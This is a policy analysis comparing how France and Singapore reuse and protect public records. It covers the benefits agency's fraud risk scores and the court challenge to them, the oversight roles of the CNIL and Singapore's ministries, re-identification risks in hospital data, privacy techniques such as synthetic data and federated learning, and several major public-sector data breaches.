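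That percentage makes the algorithm look less important than it is, because most of the agency's 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons with other public bodies' files, which a family would probably never notice. The algorithm prompted 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out on documents or in person, or about 160,000, according to the agency's press kit. According to Cnaf (2026), a technical note on the new model, 26% of the frauds the agency detects are found through checks prompted by the algorithm, second only to the 30% found by a specialist national unit.

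A quarter of the frauds came from 6.5% of inspectors' checks, which suggests that the scores direct inspectors to the right files. Part of the difference may come from the kind of check, because a home visit will uncover more than a review of a payslip. La Quadrature uses the agency's own statistics to dispute the algorithm's effectiveness. The amounts are also small relative to the budget. Cnaf reported 449.2 million euros of detected fraud from all its methods in 2024, about 0.4% of what it paid out, and 508.8 million in 2025.

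The strongest evidence on who gets checked comes from the agency's statistics department. Its October 2025 study, which the claimants obtained, compared the 5% of households with the highest scores with all households on the agency's books in 2024. Single parents, especially women living alone with children, were over-represented among the high scorers, as were unemployed people, people on the minimum wage or less, and couples with at least one foreign partner. People from outside the EU were over-represented under both the old and new models, although the new model uses neither nationality nor address. Other variables, such as unstable income, evidently carry some of the same information.

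The agency defended itself by saying that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. This is hard to accept, because the study covered every household and so had no sampling error. But the study doesn't show that the model is wrong about these groups. Someone who changes jobs often and receives three means-tested benefits has to report more changes than a salaried couple receiving only family allowance, and will probably make more mistakes, so an accurate model would give them a higher score. The agency made a similar argument to the court. It said that its targeting "by construction" affects low-income households more than better-off ones, and that choosing files at random or by the size of the payments would simply shift the pressure to other households.

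The dispute is partly about whether a state may check people more often because their circumstances make errors more likely. A better test of the model would compare it with random checks. If inspectors found overpayments in, for example, 8% of randomly chosen single mothers' files and 4% of other files, they would have some reason to check single mothers more often, though not ten times as often. The agency already does some random checks, so it could publish the comparison. Its checks sometimes find money owed to claimants, but the 2026 model ranks people only by the risk that they have been overpaid. The agency could add a second score for the risk of underpayment.

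### The court challenge

On 15 October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature, Amnesty International France and the French lawyers' union SAF, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's refusal to withdraw the algorithm. The agency had not answered their request by 16 September, which legally counts as a refusal. The Défenseur des droits, the independent official who deals with discrimination, submitted observations that La Quadrature cites in support of its case.

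Few of the claimants' arguments depend on purpose limitation. Checking that a benefit is correct is closely related to paying it, so the reuse would probably count as compatible, and the CNIL authorised the system in March 2010. The claimants rely on other rules, including Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The claimants argue that the same reasoning applies to the benefits score.

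The agency replies that the inspector decides, and that a score is not an administrative act. But its own ethics committee heard in November 2025 that a court could treat the system as automated decision-making if it found the score decisive, even with a person involved, according to the meeting's minutes (Cnaf, 2025). The minutes also record that almost all files in the top 1% of scores are checked, which is the claimants' best argument. However, a check is less serious than a refused loan, since a family whose file is in order should lose only time and peace of mind. The court may therefore decide that the effect is not "significant".

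A ranking can save inspectors a lot of time overall while making little difference to any one household. The claimants therefore go too far when they add that a score with no significant effect must be useless, and so unnecessary under the GDPR.

The claimants also accuse the agency of direct discrimination, because the model adds points for characteristics that French law protects, such as family situation and economic vulnerability. The agency says it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants answer that using them to pay someone is different from using them to select someone for inspection. That distinction seems right, and it is the part of the case closest to purpose limitation, because a fact about a child or partner that is harmless when used to calculate benefits can be harmful when used to decide whom to inspect.

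In January 2026 ten more organisations, including European digital rights groups, joined the dispute, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, whose answer would guide courts across the EU. The claimants also asked that, if the court rejected their other requests, it end the system from January 2026 because of the new model. By early December 2026, more than two years after the application, there was no sign of a judgment.

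### Reuse that Parliament authorised

France's Parliament has explicitly authorized some reuse. The 2020 Finance Act let tax and customs officials collect content that people had posted publicly on online platforms, in a three-year trial to find undeclared businesses or taxpayers who falsely claimed to live abroad. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the scheme in December 2019 but struck down one of its uses. The law forbade facial recognition and required officials to delete sensitive data within five days. Parliament later extended the trial.

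Article L. 114-16 of France's social security code also lets judicial authorities tell the benefits agency about any sign of benefit fraud they come across in any proceedings. A related article lets administrations exchange all information "useful" for finding fraud. Local anti-fraud committees, known as CODAF, bring benefits offices, health insurers and the employment service together with the police.

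La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that the police use this arrangement to request several thousand benefit checks a year, and need only a suspicion to do so. It has documented cases in which the agency checked the benefits of "yellow vest" protesters after police arrested them at a demonstration. Information also goes from the police to inspectors. A former inspector told the association that colleagues routinely telephoned police contacts to ask what was on file about a claimant, then had the police send it formally. Inspectors could also note the number plates outside a house and ask who owned the cars, usually to check whether a woman who claimed to live alone did so.

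The account of the telephone calls comes from one witness, and the association is a party to the dispute. But the law's wording shows how broad it is. A police report may contain details about someone's family because they were the victim of a crime, and the code lets that information reach a benefits inspector if it suggests fraud. Parliament had a legitimate aim, since people who conceal income take money meant for others. It could have pursued that aim by listing the files inspectors may consult, or by requiring them to put their requests in writing before anyone opens a file.

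In November 2026 La Quadrature went to court to challenge the protocols meant to regulate these exchanges and the constitutionality of the statute behind them. It argues that the protocols let administrations exchange whatever they like.

### What limited reuse

| Reuse | What permitted it | What has limited it so far |
|---|---|---|
| Police use of TraceTogether data | The Criminal Procedure Code | Publicity, then a statute within a month |
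| Risk scores for benefit claimants | The agency's own decision, which the CNIL authorised | Publicity and pressure from associations, which led the agency to publish its code and drop some variables |
| Tax officials' collection of online posts | The 2020 Finance Act | Conditions in the Act and the Constitutional Council |
| Police information for benefits inspectors | The social security code | Little beyond the requirement that the exchange concern fraud |

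Data protection regulators did not stop any of the main cases of data reuse. France's CNIL had approved the benefits scores long before La Quadrature published its analysis, and Singapore's PDPC had no power over the police or the health ministry. No court has stopped any of them, although the Conseil d'État still could. A ruling from the EU Court of Justice would bind other agencies as well, unlike a change Cnaf makes to its own model.

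In both countries, the new limits came after publicity. In Singapore, the government that wanted police access also wrote the limit, and could pass it in weeks because it held a large majority. Balakrishnan told MPs that the law was not meant to set a precedent, so its protection does not extend to future datasets. In France, the associations could force some disclosure without the government's cooperation, but the agency continued to score households throughout.

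The TraceTogether law also sets the clearest limit of the four, because it lists the offences that justify police use, and officials can check a request against that list. French law is just as specific in forbidding the use of SNDS data to change insurance premiums. But for benefit files it mostly relies on the word "useful", and almost anything about a claimant's private life could be useful to an inspector who wants to know whether she lives alone.

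## Who checks the government

Public attention led Singapore to limit police use of TraceTogether data and the French benefits agency to publish its code, but only after outsiders had noticed a problem. Routine oversight has to catch problems that outsiders don't notice. France assigns much of this oversight to the CNIL, whose members take no instructions from ministers. Singapore relies on ministers, senior officials and auditors who apply the government's own rules.

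### Why Singapore left agencies out of the PDPA

The government's main argument is that agencies serve the public together. In February 2019, the Ministry of Communications and Information told Parliament that the PSGA lets agencies manage personal data "as a common resource" (MCI, 2019). For example, when someone applies for financial help at a Social Service Office, staff can use other agencies' records to check eligibility and ask for fewer documents. The Public Sector Data Security Review Committee, which the prime minister set up a few weeks later, gave the example that people would expect the education ministry to get children's details from the immigration authority to make sure they are enrolled in primary school, but wouldn't expect a tuition centre to know which other centres a child attends.

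This is a good reason to exempt sharing between agencies from the consent rule, but not to exempt agencies from duties that have little to do with sharing, such as securing files, correcting errors and telling people about a breach. Chen Show Mao, an opposition MP, argued in the 2012 debate that the bill's existing exceptions, such as those for investigations, would have given agencies some flexibility.

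The ministry made a second argument in April 2019, after a contractor had exposed the details of more than 800,000 blood donors. MCI (2019) told Parliament that agencies already followed "comparable if not higher standards", and that fining them was "not meaningful" because the same public purse would pay. But earlier that year the PDPC had fined two state-owned healthcare companies a total of 1 million Singapore dollars over a theft of patients' records. The PDPA covered them because they were companies, but the public purse paid those fines too. A fine also comes with a published decision that explains what went wrong. The Committee made a stronger version of the argument when it warned that a fine could leave an agency with less money for services.

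The ministry also said that people have the same recourse against an agency as against a company, since they can complain, seek mediation or sue. But complaints about a company go to the PDPC, which can order changes and impose fines, while complaints about an agency went to GovTech, the government's own technology agency. The PDPA also lets people sue a company for losses caused by a breach of its main duties, but to sue an agency they would need another legal ground, such as breach of confidence.

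Even if the PDPA covered agencies, Singapore would still not have a regulator like the CNIL. The PDPC is part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a statutory board under the ministry that now makes data policy. The law gives it some protection. In *Reply on Public Sector (Governance) Bill* (Ong, 2018), the minister then in charge of the bill named the Authority among the boards that exercise their own discretion over licences, which ministers' directions cannot impede. It is unclear whether a regulator in that position would publicly reprimand its own ministry.

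### What the Instruction Manuals require

Since 2001 Singapore's government has set its data rules in Instruction Manuals, which bind officials but are not legislation. The manuals cover the use, retention, sharing and security of data. Agencies must undergo regular audits. The public couldn't read the rules until the 2019 review. The government has since published a summary of those on personal data.

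Much of the July 2021 version that Smart Nation published resembles the PDPA. An agency must display a privacy statement on its digital services, keep a record of the purposes for which it uses personal data, and answer questions about its policies. When an agency needs consent, it may not use deception to get it or demand more data than the service reasonably requires.

An agency doesn't need consent if a ministerial direction covers the use, a law authorises it, or the agency considers it necessary in the public interest. In these cases, it also doesn't have to tell people why it wants their data, though special rules apply to public employees.

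The right to see one's own file is more useful. People can ask an agency for the data they gave it and how it used or disclosed that data in the past twelve months. A disabled woman could ask the social ministry whether it had passed her details to a charity. The PDPA gives her no right to ask this. The agency must leave out disclosures it made to the police under a written law without her consent. The rule covers only data she provided, so it probably doesn't cover a risk score that a model calculated about her.

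The document states at the front that the government may change the policies without publishing the change, and that it accepts no liability for losses people suffer by relying on the text. A resident who gets no answer can complain to the agency or to another part of government, but has no regulator to appeal to.

### What the 2019 review found and changed

The Committee inspected 336 of the government's 2,840 computer systems, across 94 agencies, between April and October 2019. It started with five agencies that hold especially sensitive records, including the tax authority and the health ministry. About 75% of agencies had broken at least one of the government's rules. The Committee rated 64% of agencies low-risk, 23% medium-risk and 13% high-risk.

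Inspectors chose sensitive and exposed systems, so a typical system probably had fewer problems. But they checked only three or four per agency, so a fuller search might have found breaches in more than 75% of agencies. The most common failings were mundane ones that let a curious or dishonest insider go unnoticed. Agencies didn't review the activity logs of administrators with wide access, didn't check who still needed an account, and sent highly sensitive emails without encryption.

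The Committee also found weaknesses in how the government responded to incidents. Each agency judged the severity of its own, decided case by case whether to tell the people affected, and ran its own inquiry. Members of the public had no central place to report a problem. The government accepted every recommendation, and the main changes were these:

| Before the review | After it |
|---|---|
| No central contact point for the public | A contact centre, open since April 2020 |
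| Agencies decided case by case whether to notify people | Agencies must notify people of a breach likely to cause significant harm, and decide within 72 hours of confirming it, unless notice would harm the public interest |
| Affected agencies ran their own inquiries | Someone from outside the agency leads the inquiry if an incident could seriously harm a person |
| Contractors acting for an agency fell outside the PDPA's main duties | The PDPA covers them, since February 2021 |
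| Unpublished rules | A published summary and a yearly update |

For the most serious incidents, such as those that cause a death, the Committee wanted a minister to convene a formal committee of inquiry and publish its findings, with redactions where necessary. For other serious incidents, the investigator may be a retired official or an expert from outside government, but is appointed by the head of the civil service and so is independent of the agency but not of the government.

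The review is also the best evidence for the Singapore model. A central team with the prime minister's backing inspected every agency in about seven months, and the government then gave them all the same tools. An outside regulator can order one body to fix a problem but can't buy software for a whole government. By March 2024 every eligible system used software that removes accounts officials no longer need, which addresses one of the most common failings.

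Ministers also answer to Parliament for their agencies. Singapore's Auditor-General, whose reports are public, has repeatedly criticised how agencies control administrator accounts. Ong told Parliament in 2018 that officials who feel improper pressure from a minister can go to their permanent secretary, the head of the civil service, the Public Service Commission or the anti-corruption bureau.

### What the incident counts show

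The government grades data incidents as low, medium, high, severe or very severe, according to their impact on individuals, organisations, agencies and the state. Magzter's *Incidents of data leaks in public sector rose by 10 in 2023* defines medium severity as minor inconvenience to the people affected.

| Financial year | Incidents | Severity | Official explanation of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
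| 2019 | 75 | – | – |
| 2020 | 108 | None high or above | More data in use, more awareness among officials |
| 2021 | 178 | 52 medium, 126 low | The same, in line with trends elsewhere |
| 2022 | 182 | 46 medium, 136 low | More sharing between agencies, more awareness |
| 2023 | 201 | 29 medium, 172 low | More digital services, more awareness |

The number of government data incidents in Singapore grew more than two and a half times in four years. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, which has taken over this work, emphasised in its *Fifth Update on the Government's Personal Data Protection Efforts* (2024) that no incident had reached high severity for four years in a row.

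After 2021, the number of incidents graded minor rose while the number graded more serious stayed level or fell. This supports the government's account that officials were simply reporting more, but the figures would look the same if the graders, who work for the government, had become more lenient. Nobody outside the government has published a check on a sample of the grades.

The public brings few data incidents to light. The *Second Update on the Government's Personal Data Protection Efforts* (2021), from the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office (SNDGO), attributed 6 of the 108 incidents in financial year 2020 to public reports, and SNDGO's *Third update on the Government's personal data protection efforts* (2022) attributed 14 of the 178 incidents in the following year to them. This could mean that internal detection works well, or that people rarely find out when an agency mishandles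 their data. The second is likely, because agencies seldom have to tell people what they do with their data.

The counts also leave out any use that the rules permit. Police access to TraceTogether data was lawful, so it would not have counted as an incident. An authorisation that gave a charity far more data than it needed would not count either, unless someone then leaked it.

There may be no newer figures. In mid-2026, MDDI's *Review of public sector data security practices*, which lists the government's updates, still ended with the 2024 edition. That edition covers the year to March 2024 and reports that all 24 of the Committee's measures, one of which was the yearly update, are in place. In January 2026 Lau told Parliament that the government would continue to report on data incidents.

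### The charge of "executive discretion"

In the January debate on extending data sharing to outside partners, the opposition MP He Ting Ru said the bill moved Singapore from a rule-based model towards one that relied on executive discretion. She didn't object to discretion as such, but wanted it to be "bounded, reviewable, and transparent". She asked who would make sure a direction was not too broad, what someone could do about a mistaken one, and how Parliament would stay informed.

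Lau replied that there was "no such shift". She said that the seven purposes and all the existing data rules remained in place, and that the minister's authorisation was an extra safeguard.

She is right about sharing between agencies. Under section 4 of the PSGA, which the Commonwealth reproduces, ministers have decided what agencies may share since 2018, so that system already relied on their discretion. He Ting Ru's description fits sharing with outside partners better. There, the amendment changes who can set the limit, from the person concerned, Parliament or the common law to a minister or senior delegate. The government argued for the bill on the grounds that the old limits were too uncertain and too slow.

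The discretion has legal limits, and a court could quash an authorisation that fell outside the Act. But someone would have to know about the authorisation to challenge it, and Lau had not agreed to a public register. The routes she offered people with concerns all lead to the parties to the arrangement or to another part of government.

### Who pays when a partner misuses data

Tiong made a narrower criticism, that the bill created criminal offences for employees who misuse shared data but no penalty for their employer. He accepted that the PDPA penalises companies for misusing personal data, with fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. For other data, he said, a company could build a business on misuse and face no direct liability, while its staff risked prison.

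Lau listed four kinds of liability in reply: fines under the PDPA, claims under the contract, prosecution of individuals who misuse personal data, and new offences under the PSGA for other data. She concluded that the PDPA or the PSGA would penalise misuse of any data the government shares.

| Who misuses the shared data | Personal data | Other data, such as business records |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the partner | Prosecution under the PDPA | Prosecution under the new PSGA offences |
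| The partner itself | Fines from the PDPC; claims under the contract | Claims under the contract or for breach of confidence; loss of access |
| An official | Prosecution under the PSGA | Prosecution under the PSGA |
| The agency itself | No fine | No fine |

Her conclusion is true of individuals, since she said in her opening speech that the new offences apply to "individuals within the external partners". But according to her reply, the only recourse against a company that misuses business records is the contract. Tiong was therefore right about the gap, but he overstated it when he said the company would face no direct liability, because the agency can sue the company and cut off its access.

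A contract is weaker than a regulator because the agency has to decide to enforce it against a partner whose services it may still need, and because damages normally reflect the agency's loss, not the company's profit. If a trade association's consultant used confidential figures on small firms to advise their larger competitor, the ministry might lose nothing, and the small firms that were harmed aren't parties to the contract. The ministry could reduce the problem by writing a fixed penalty into its standard terms, as far as contract law allows, or Parliament could let the PDPC fine organisations for misusing any government data.

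Tiong also asked what had happened to the proposal in MDDI's *Public consultation on amendments to the Public Sector (Governance) Act* for partners to face data governance requirements similar to those for agencies. Lau pointed to the terms of use, which each agency imposes by contract.

Neither MP pressed the question of the agency's own responsibility. An official who follows a direction that allows far too much sharing doesn't commit the disclosure offence. If a ministry gives a charity more data than it needs under a validly signed direction, no organisation faces a penalty.

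### What the CNIL can do to the French state

The CNIL has eighteen members, including parliamentarians, senior judges and people chosen for their expertise. The GDPR requires them to act with complete independence. The government still has some influence, because the president appoints the chair and the state budget funds the CNIL.

The CNIL can inspect a ministry's premises and files, issue a formal notice, reprimand the ministry publicly and order it to comply with the law. The GDPR lets each country decide whether its regulator may fine public authorities. French law allows the CNIL to fine local councils, public hospitals and national agencies with their own legal identity. It rules out both fines and daily penalties where the data is processed by the state itself, meaning ministries and the services under them.

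| Date | Public body | What it had done | What the CNIL imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Interior ministry | Flew police drones with cameras, without a legal framework, to monitor lockdowns and demonstrations | A reprimand and an order to stop |
| October 2021 | RATP, the Paris transport operator | Listed the days staff had spent on strike in files used to decide promotions | A fine of 400,000 euros |
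| November 2023 | Two ministries | Used contact details from officials' online payslip service to send them a message defending the pension reform | Reprimands |
| January 2026 | France Travail, the employment agency | Failed to secure jobseekers' records | A fine of 5 million euros and an order, with a penalty of 5,000 euros for each day of delay |

The France Travail fine goes to the state budget, so Singapore's point about the public purse applies here. The order with a daily penalty is probably more useful, since the agency pays no penalty if it fixes the problem on time.

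The pension message is the strongest case for an independent authority. The ministries had collected contact details to tell people about their pay, but used them to argue for a disputed policy. An internal auditor would have had to report their own minister for a message the whole government supported. The CNIL had less to fear from acting against the ministries, even if it could only impose a reprimand.

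Reprimands don't seem to deter the interior ministry much. It broke the rules three times in four years, for which a company would expect a large fine. After the reprimand over drones, the CNIL issued another in September 2021 because the ministry had kept records in its national fingerprint file longer than the law allowed. In October 2024 the CNIL reprimanded it again, along with the justice ministry, over out-of-date entries in a police file of past investigations.

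### Opinions, and the courts

The government must consult the CNIL on bills and decrees about personal data, but it can disregard the CNIL's opinion. Under the original 1978 law, a ministry that wanted to create a file against the CNIL's advice needed the agreement of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on decrees and also judges cases. Parliament removed that requirement in 2004. The CNIL's opinion on such a file is now usually public.

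In 2016 the French government decided by decree to merge its passport and identity card files into one database that holds data, including fingerprints, on nearly the whole population. The CNIL thought Parliament should debate a project of that size first. The government went ahead, and the Conseil d'État rejected the legal challenges in 2018.

The CNIL also objected to Alicem, an app that used facial recognition to give people a digital identity. It advised in 2018 that users' consent was not free, because the app offered no alternative to the face scan. The government issued the decree authorizing the app in 2019 anyway. In 2020 the Conseil d'État upheld the decree, reasoning that people could reach the same online services by other means. The government replaced Alicem in 2022 with an app that doesn't use facial recognition, so the CNIL's objection may have had some effect.

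Courts have sometimes acted faster and more forcefully than the regulator. La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, a human rights association, challenged the Paris police's use of drones during the first lockdown. On 18 May 2020 the Conseil d'État ordered the state to stop until it had a proper legal framework. The police kept using drones at demonstrations, and in December the court again ordered them to stop. The CNIL issued its reprimand three weeks later, eight months after the first order.

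Parliament then tried to authorise the drones, but the Constitutional Council struck down the provisions in May 2021 because they did not protect privacy well enough. A narrower law in January 2022 allowed police to use drones, with limits on when they may fly them. Reaching that result took two associations, a regulator and two courts. The Singapore government wrote its limits on TraceTogether data in a month. France's process was slower, but the government could not decide on its own when to end it.

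The CNIL is also small for its job. In 2024 it had about 300 staff to oversee companies and public bodies in a country of more than 68 million people. It received about 17,800 complaints, nearly 60 per employee. It carried out 321 inspections and imposed 87 sanctions, most of them through a simplified procedure that caps fines at 20,000 euros. Singapore's review examined slightly more than 321 systems in seven months, all of them in government. A French ministry can therefore expect a rigorous inspection only occasionally. The CNIL's independence also doesn't guarantee that it will object, since it authorised the benefits agency's risk scores in 2010.

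### What evidence would show that one model protects people better

Singapore's agencies reported 201 incidents in financial year 2023, while organisations notified the CNIL of more than 5,600 breaches in 2024. These totals shouldn't be compared, because the French figure includes private companies, France's population is more than ten times larger, and the two countries don't count the same things.

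Repeating the 2019 inspection would provide much better evidence. The original provides a baseline, and a new team could choose systems at random, apply the same rules and publish the results. If the share of agencies with a breach had fallen from 75% to, say, 20%, that would be strong evidence that internal oversight works. France would need to inspect its own ministries by the same method, which the CNIL could do only with more staff or help from the state's auditors.

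Inspectors could also sample the logs of who opened which records and ask officials to explain unusual entries. Snooping by officials rarely leads to an incident report or a complaint, so it barely appears in either country's figures.

Researchers outside government could test how well people can exercise their rights by having volunteers in each country ask the same kinds of agency what data is held about them and who has received it. The researchers would record how many volunteers got a complete answer, how long it took, and what happened when they complained about a refusal. France would probably do better because a regulator can order an agency to reply, but its patients' federation and digital rights groups report enough difficulties to make this uncertain.

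Singapore could also provide a natural experiment. Since February 2021 the PDPC has been able to fine contractors acting for agencies, but not the agencies themselves. If the government published data on the incidents each group caused before and after that date, researchers could see whether contractors improved faster than agencies. That would be a fair test of whether an outside regulator with the power to fine adds anything to contracts and internal rules, although contractors' work may have changed in other ways over that period.

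None of these tests measures whether the authorities stop uses of data that are lawful but unwise, where independence should matter most. Measuring that would require both governments to publish the proposals that a minister, a committee or the CNIL refused or narrowed, with reasons. If Singapore's ministers rejected or narrowed a good share of officials' requests, the charge of unchecked discretion would be much weaker. A record of approving nearly everything would be harder to interpret, because officials may drop weak requests before a minister sees them.

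## Whether shared records can be kept secure, and whether the host matters

Even an authorised use of public records can harm people if someone identifies them in the file or steals it. A few details can be enough to identify someone in a file without names. Thieves have mostly not needed to identify people this way, because they can steal files that contain names.

### How few details identify a patient

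French hospital records link a patient's separate stays through a permanent code derived from the patient's social security number, date of birth, sex and other details, according to *Les grandes sources de données sur les établissements de santé* (2022), published by DREES, the health ministry's statistics department.

Suppose Claire Morel went into hospital on 4 March and again on 2 April, and a neighbour who noticed both absences gets hold of the coded file. He also knows her month of birth and her postcode, which covers 50,000 people. According to DREES's *Les parcours de soins hospitaliers* (2024), 12,868,300 people stayed in French hospitals in 2022, almost one resident in five, and 70% of them had a single episode of care.

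If birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years, about 52 people in the postcode share Claire's month of birth. About ten of them went into hospital that year, and three of those ten, including Claire, went more than once. A year has 66,430 possible pairs of days, so the chance that either of the other two went in on the same two days as Claire is about 1 in 33,000.

The same calculation works for files with more or less detail. The département (an administrative district) in the table has 1.9 million people, about as many as the one around Lyon.

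| What the neighbour can compare | Other patients who would match, on average |
|---|---|
| Month of birth, postcode, both dates | 0.00003 |
| Month of birth, postcode, one date | 0.02 |
| Month of birth, both dates, no postcode | 0.06 |
| Year of birth, département, days between the two stays | 7 |
| Year of birth, département, month of each stay | 19 |

These figures are rough. Hospitals admit more people on weekdays, and DREES notes that people who go several times a year tend to have particular illnesses, such as blood disorders or tumours. Some go every week or two, so they match many pairs of dates. But real files give similar results. A 2013 report to the health minister cited an estimate that six details, including postcode, month of birth and length of stay, would single out 89% of the patients who went into hospital in 2008, and all those who went at least twice. The following year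 an official working group, whose report DREES (2014) published, examined the risk in hospital files and in a sample of insurance records that already circulated fairly widely.

The SNDS holds data from 2006 onwards, according to Health Data Hub's *Formation sur le SNDS et ses modalités d'accès* (2026), so anyone who found Claire's row could see twenty years of her medicines and hospital stays.

Blurring the data protects Claire but can make the data useless for a study. The company that wants to predict readmission within thirty days can't use a file that gives only the month of each stay, because a stay in March and another in April could be one day apart or sixty. It could use a file that gives the number of days between stays, 29 in Claire's case, without the dates. About seven other patients would then match her, but the company could no longer see the effect of a winter flu epidemic.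 If the file also gave her sex, the number of matches would fall by about half, and a rare diagnosis could bring it back to zero.

### Tables and secure workspaces

Aggregation replaces patients' rows with counts, so a neighbour can't find a patient's row. It prevents most re-identification, but comparing two tables that are harmless separately can still reveal a person. If one table shows 214 patients on drug A in a district, and another shows 213 for the same district excluding one small commune, that commune has one patient on the drug. A body that publishes many tables has to check each new one against the old ones or round its figures. Aggregated tables also can't be used to train models that follow individual patients, such as Deep.Piste's.

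A secure workspace, like those French researchers use for the SNDS, keeps the records detailed and controls who sees them. It stops analysts from copying files to laptops that could be stolen, and its activity logs make it risky for them to look up a neighbour. But an analyst who recognises Claire can still remember what he read. Work is slower in a workspace, staff have to check what leaves, and the platform needs enough computing power for teams that train large models. Workspaces also gather many valuable records on a few servers, so it matters more who runs those servers.

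### Synthetic data

To make synthetic data, a developer fits a model to real records and uses it to generate artificial ones with the same patterns, such as the link between height and weight. PDPC's *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, revised 20 July 2026) explains how such data can still expose people. In one example, a synthetic dataset suggests that a community hospital has exactly one male diabetic patient over 80, who earns between 100,000 and 200,000 dollars a year. An attacker knows from social media that an 86-year-old diabetic man goes to that hospital, and has private knowledge that it has no other such patient. The attacker therefore learns the man's income range, even if no synthetic record copies his.

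The attacker might also guess that the man has high blood pressure because most elderly diabetics in the data do. That guess would work equally well on a man whose record the developer had never used, so its success is little evidence that the data leaks. To separate leaks from guesses like this, the developer in one of the guide's methods keeps back 20% to 30% of the real records, generates artificial data from the rest, and then attacks both groups. Suppose the attacks succeed against 30% of the people whose records the developer used and 25% of those whose records were kept back. The risk score is the difference between the two rates divided by the largest difference possible, or 0.05 ÷ 0.75, which is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

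There is no agreed limit for such scores. Some organisations use 0.09, about one chance in eleven, which is the limit the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use for publishing clinical data. PDPC cautions that this limit was meant for real records with identifying details removed, and that the calculation for synthetic data is very different. GovTech contributed a method to the guide that lets testers aim their attacks at people with the rarest characteristics, because testing random people may make the data look safer than it is.

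The simplest protection is to remove unusual patients before generating synthetic data, but a medical model may need those patients. Adding random noise also protects people but somewhat reduces accuracy. Synthetic data therefore works best where rare cases don't matter much. A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, made artificial copies of a research institute's heart data so that a drug company could judge its quality before paying for the real data. Software testing is an even better use, because a test file only needs the right format and a realistic range of values. Teams waiting for SNDS data can use the Health Data Hub's 1,100 artificial patients in much the same way.

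### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model without pooling their records. A coordinator sends the model to each hospital, which adjusts it using its own patients' records and sends back the adjustments. The coordinator then combines the adjustments and repeats the process. The PDPC published a guide to the method in July 2026. According to Rajah & Tann's *PDPC Launches Guide on Federated Learning*, the guide covers three stages: deciding whether the method suits an organisation, checking whether the organisation is ready, and designing the system.

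Each hospital keeps its own patient records, so a thief who breaks into the coordinator's server doesn't get them. But an attacker could still extract personal information from the model adjustments that hospitals send. *Federated learning*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists several attacks that could do this.

Hospitals can hide their adjustments from the coordinator through secure aggregation. In a simplified version, hospital A adds a random number, say 7, to its adjustment and hospital B subtracts 7 from its own. Neither figure is meaningful alone, but the two add up to the correct total. Secure aggregation doesn't stop a careless or malicious participant from spoiling the model, and GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* points out that the finished model can still leak data. Hospitals can also add noise to their adjustments before sending them, which protects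 individual patients but may make the model less accurate. GovTech sets no standard amount of noise and expects each project to justify its choice in writing.

Federated learning is also expensive to run. The roles in GovTech's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment* include a security architect, someone responsible for data protection and someone on call for system failures. GovTech's *Reference Deployment at a Glance* advises teams to use synthetic data for the first run and real data only after legal and security reviews.

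The method works most easily when several hospitals hold the same kind of record about different patients. It suits the French readmission company much less if the company wants blood tests as well as claims, because Claire's claims are at the CNAM and her blood tests are at the hospital. Someone still has to confirm that both files are hers, which is the slow part of the French procedure.

### What has leaked, and how

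The largest public-sector breaches in both countries involved named records in everyday use, so the attackers did not need to re-identify anyone. Sharing contributed to some breaches, while others were ordinary security failures.

| Breach | People or accounts affected | How it happened | Part played by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingHealth, 2018 | 1.5 million patients | Hackers broke into a hospital group's network | None |
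| France Travail, 2024 | Up to 43 million people | Attackers took over the accounts of a partner's staff | Large |
| French register of bank accounts, 2026 | 1.2 million accounts | An attacker used the login of an official from another ministry | Large |
| Singapore Land Authority, 2026 | About 70,000 people | Outsiders got into a test system that held real records | Indirect |

SingHealth is Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. Hackers entered its network in 2017, probably through a phishing email, and in June and July 2018 they copied patients' names, identity numbers, addresses and dates of birth. They also took records of the medicines given to about 160,000 people, including Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong. A committee of inquiry found that staff noticed suspicious activity but were slow to report it, that an administrator account had a weak password, and that the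 group's technology provider had left known weaknesses open. The committee thought that the attackers were skilled but that better preparation could have stopped them. The hackers took the data from the system doctors used to treat patients, so a ban on all secondary use would not have prevented the theft.

France Travail, the employment agency, shares its files with Cap emploi, a network that helps disabled people find work. In early 2024 attackers tricked their way into the accounts of Cap emploi advisers, which gave them access to the names, social security numbers and contact details of people who had registered as jobseekers over the previous twenty years. When the CNIL fined the agency 5 million euros in January 2026, it criticised weak login checks and poor monitoring of unusual activity. It also found that advisers could open the files of people they weren't helping.

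Those broad access rights let attackers turn a few stolen logins into a national breach. If each account had opened only the records of that adviser's own clients, the attackers would have reached perhaps a few hundred people per login. France Travail had another, smaller breach in July 2025, when an attacker used a training provider's account to reach the records of about 340,000 jobseekers.

The bank register breach was similar. In February 2026 the economy ministry disclosed that someone had stolen the login of an official who could consult the register through information sharing between ministries. The attacker saw account numbers and the holders' names and addresses. Neither the official nor the ministry given access had used it outside its purpose, so a rule that limits sharing to set purposes, like Singapore's seven, would have allowed the sharing and would not have stopped the thief.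 A system that only answers narrow questions, such as whether a named person has an account, would expose less than one that lets users browse.

In Singapore, the land authority's breach came to light on 3 July 2026. It involved a dataset used to develop and test the authority's property registration systems, created as far back as 1998 and updated from time to time. According to Siew (2026), in *Data for 70,000 people compromised in Singapore after government test system exposed*, the dataset was supposed to contain only mock and anonymised data but held the names, identity numbers and past property addresses of about 70,000 real people. IBM, which managed the cloud environment for testing, reported the intrusion to the authority and cut off access. The working property register was unaffected, and it was not yet clear how the intruders had got in.

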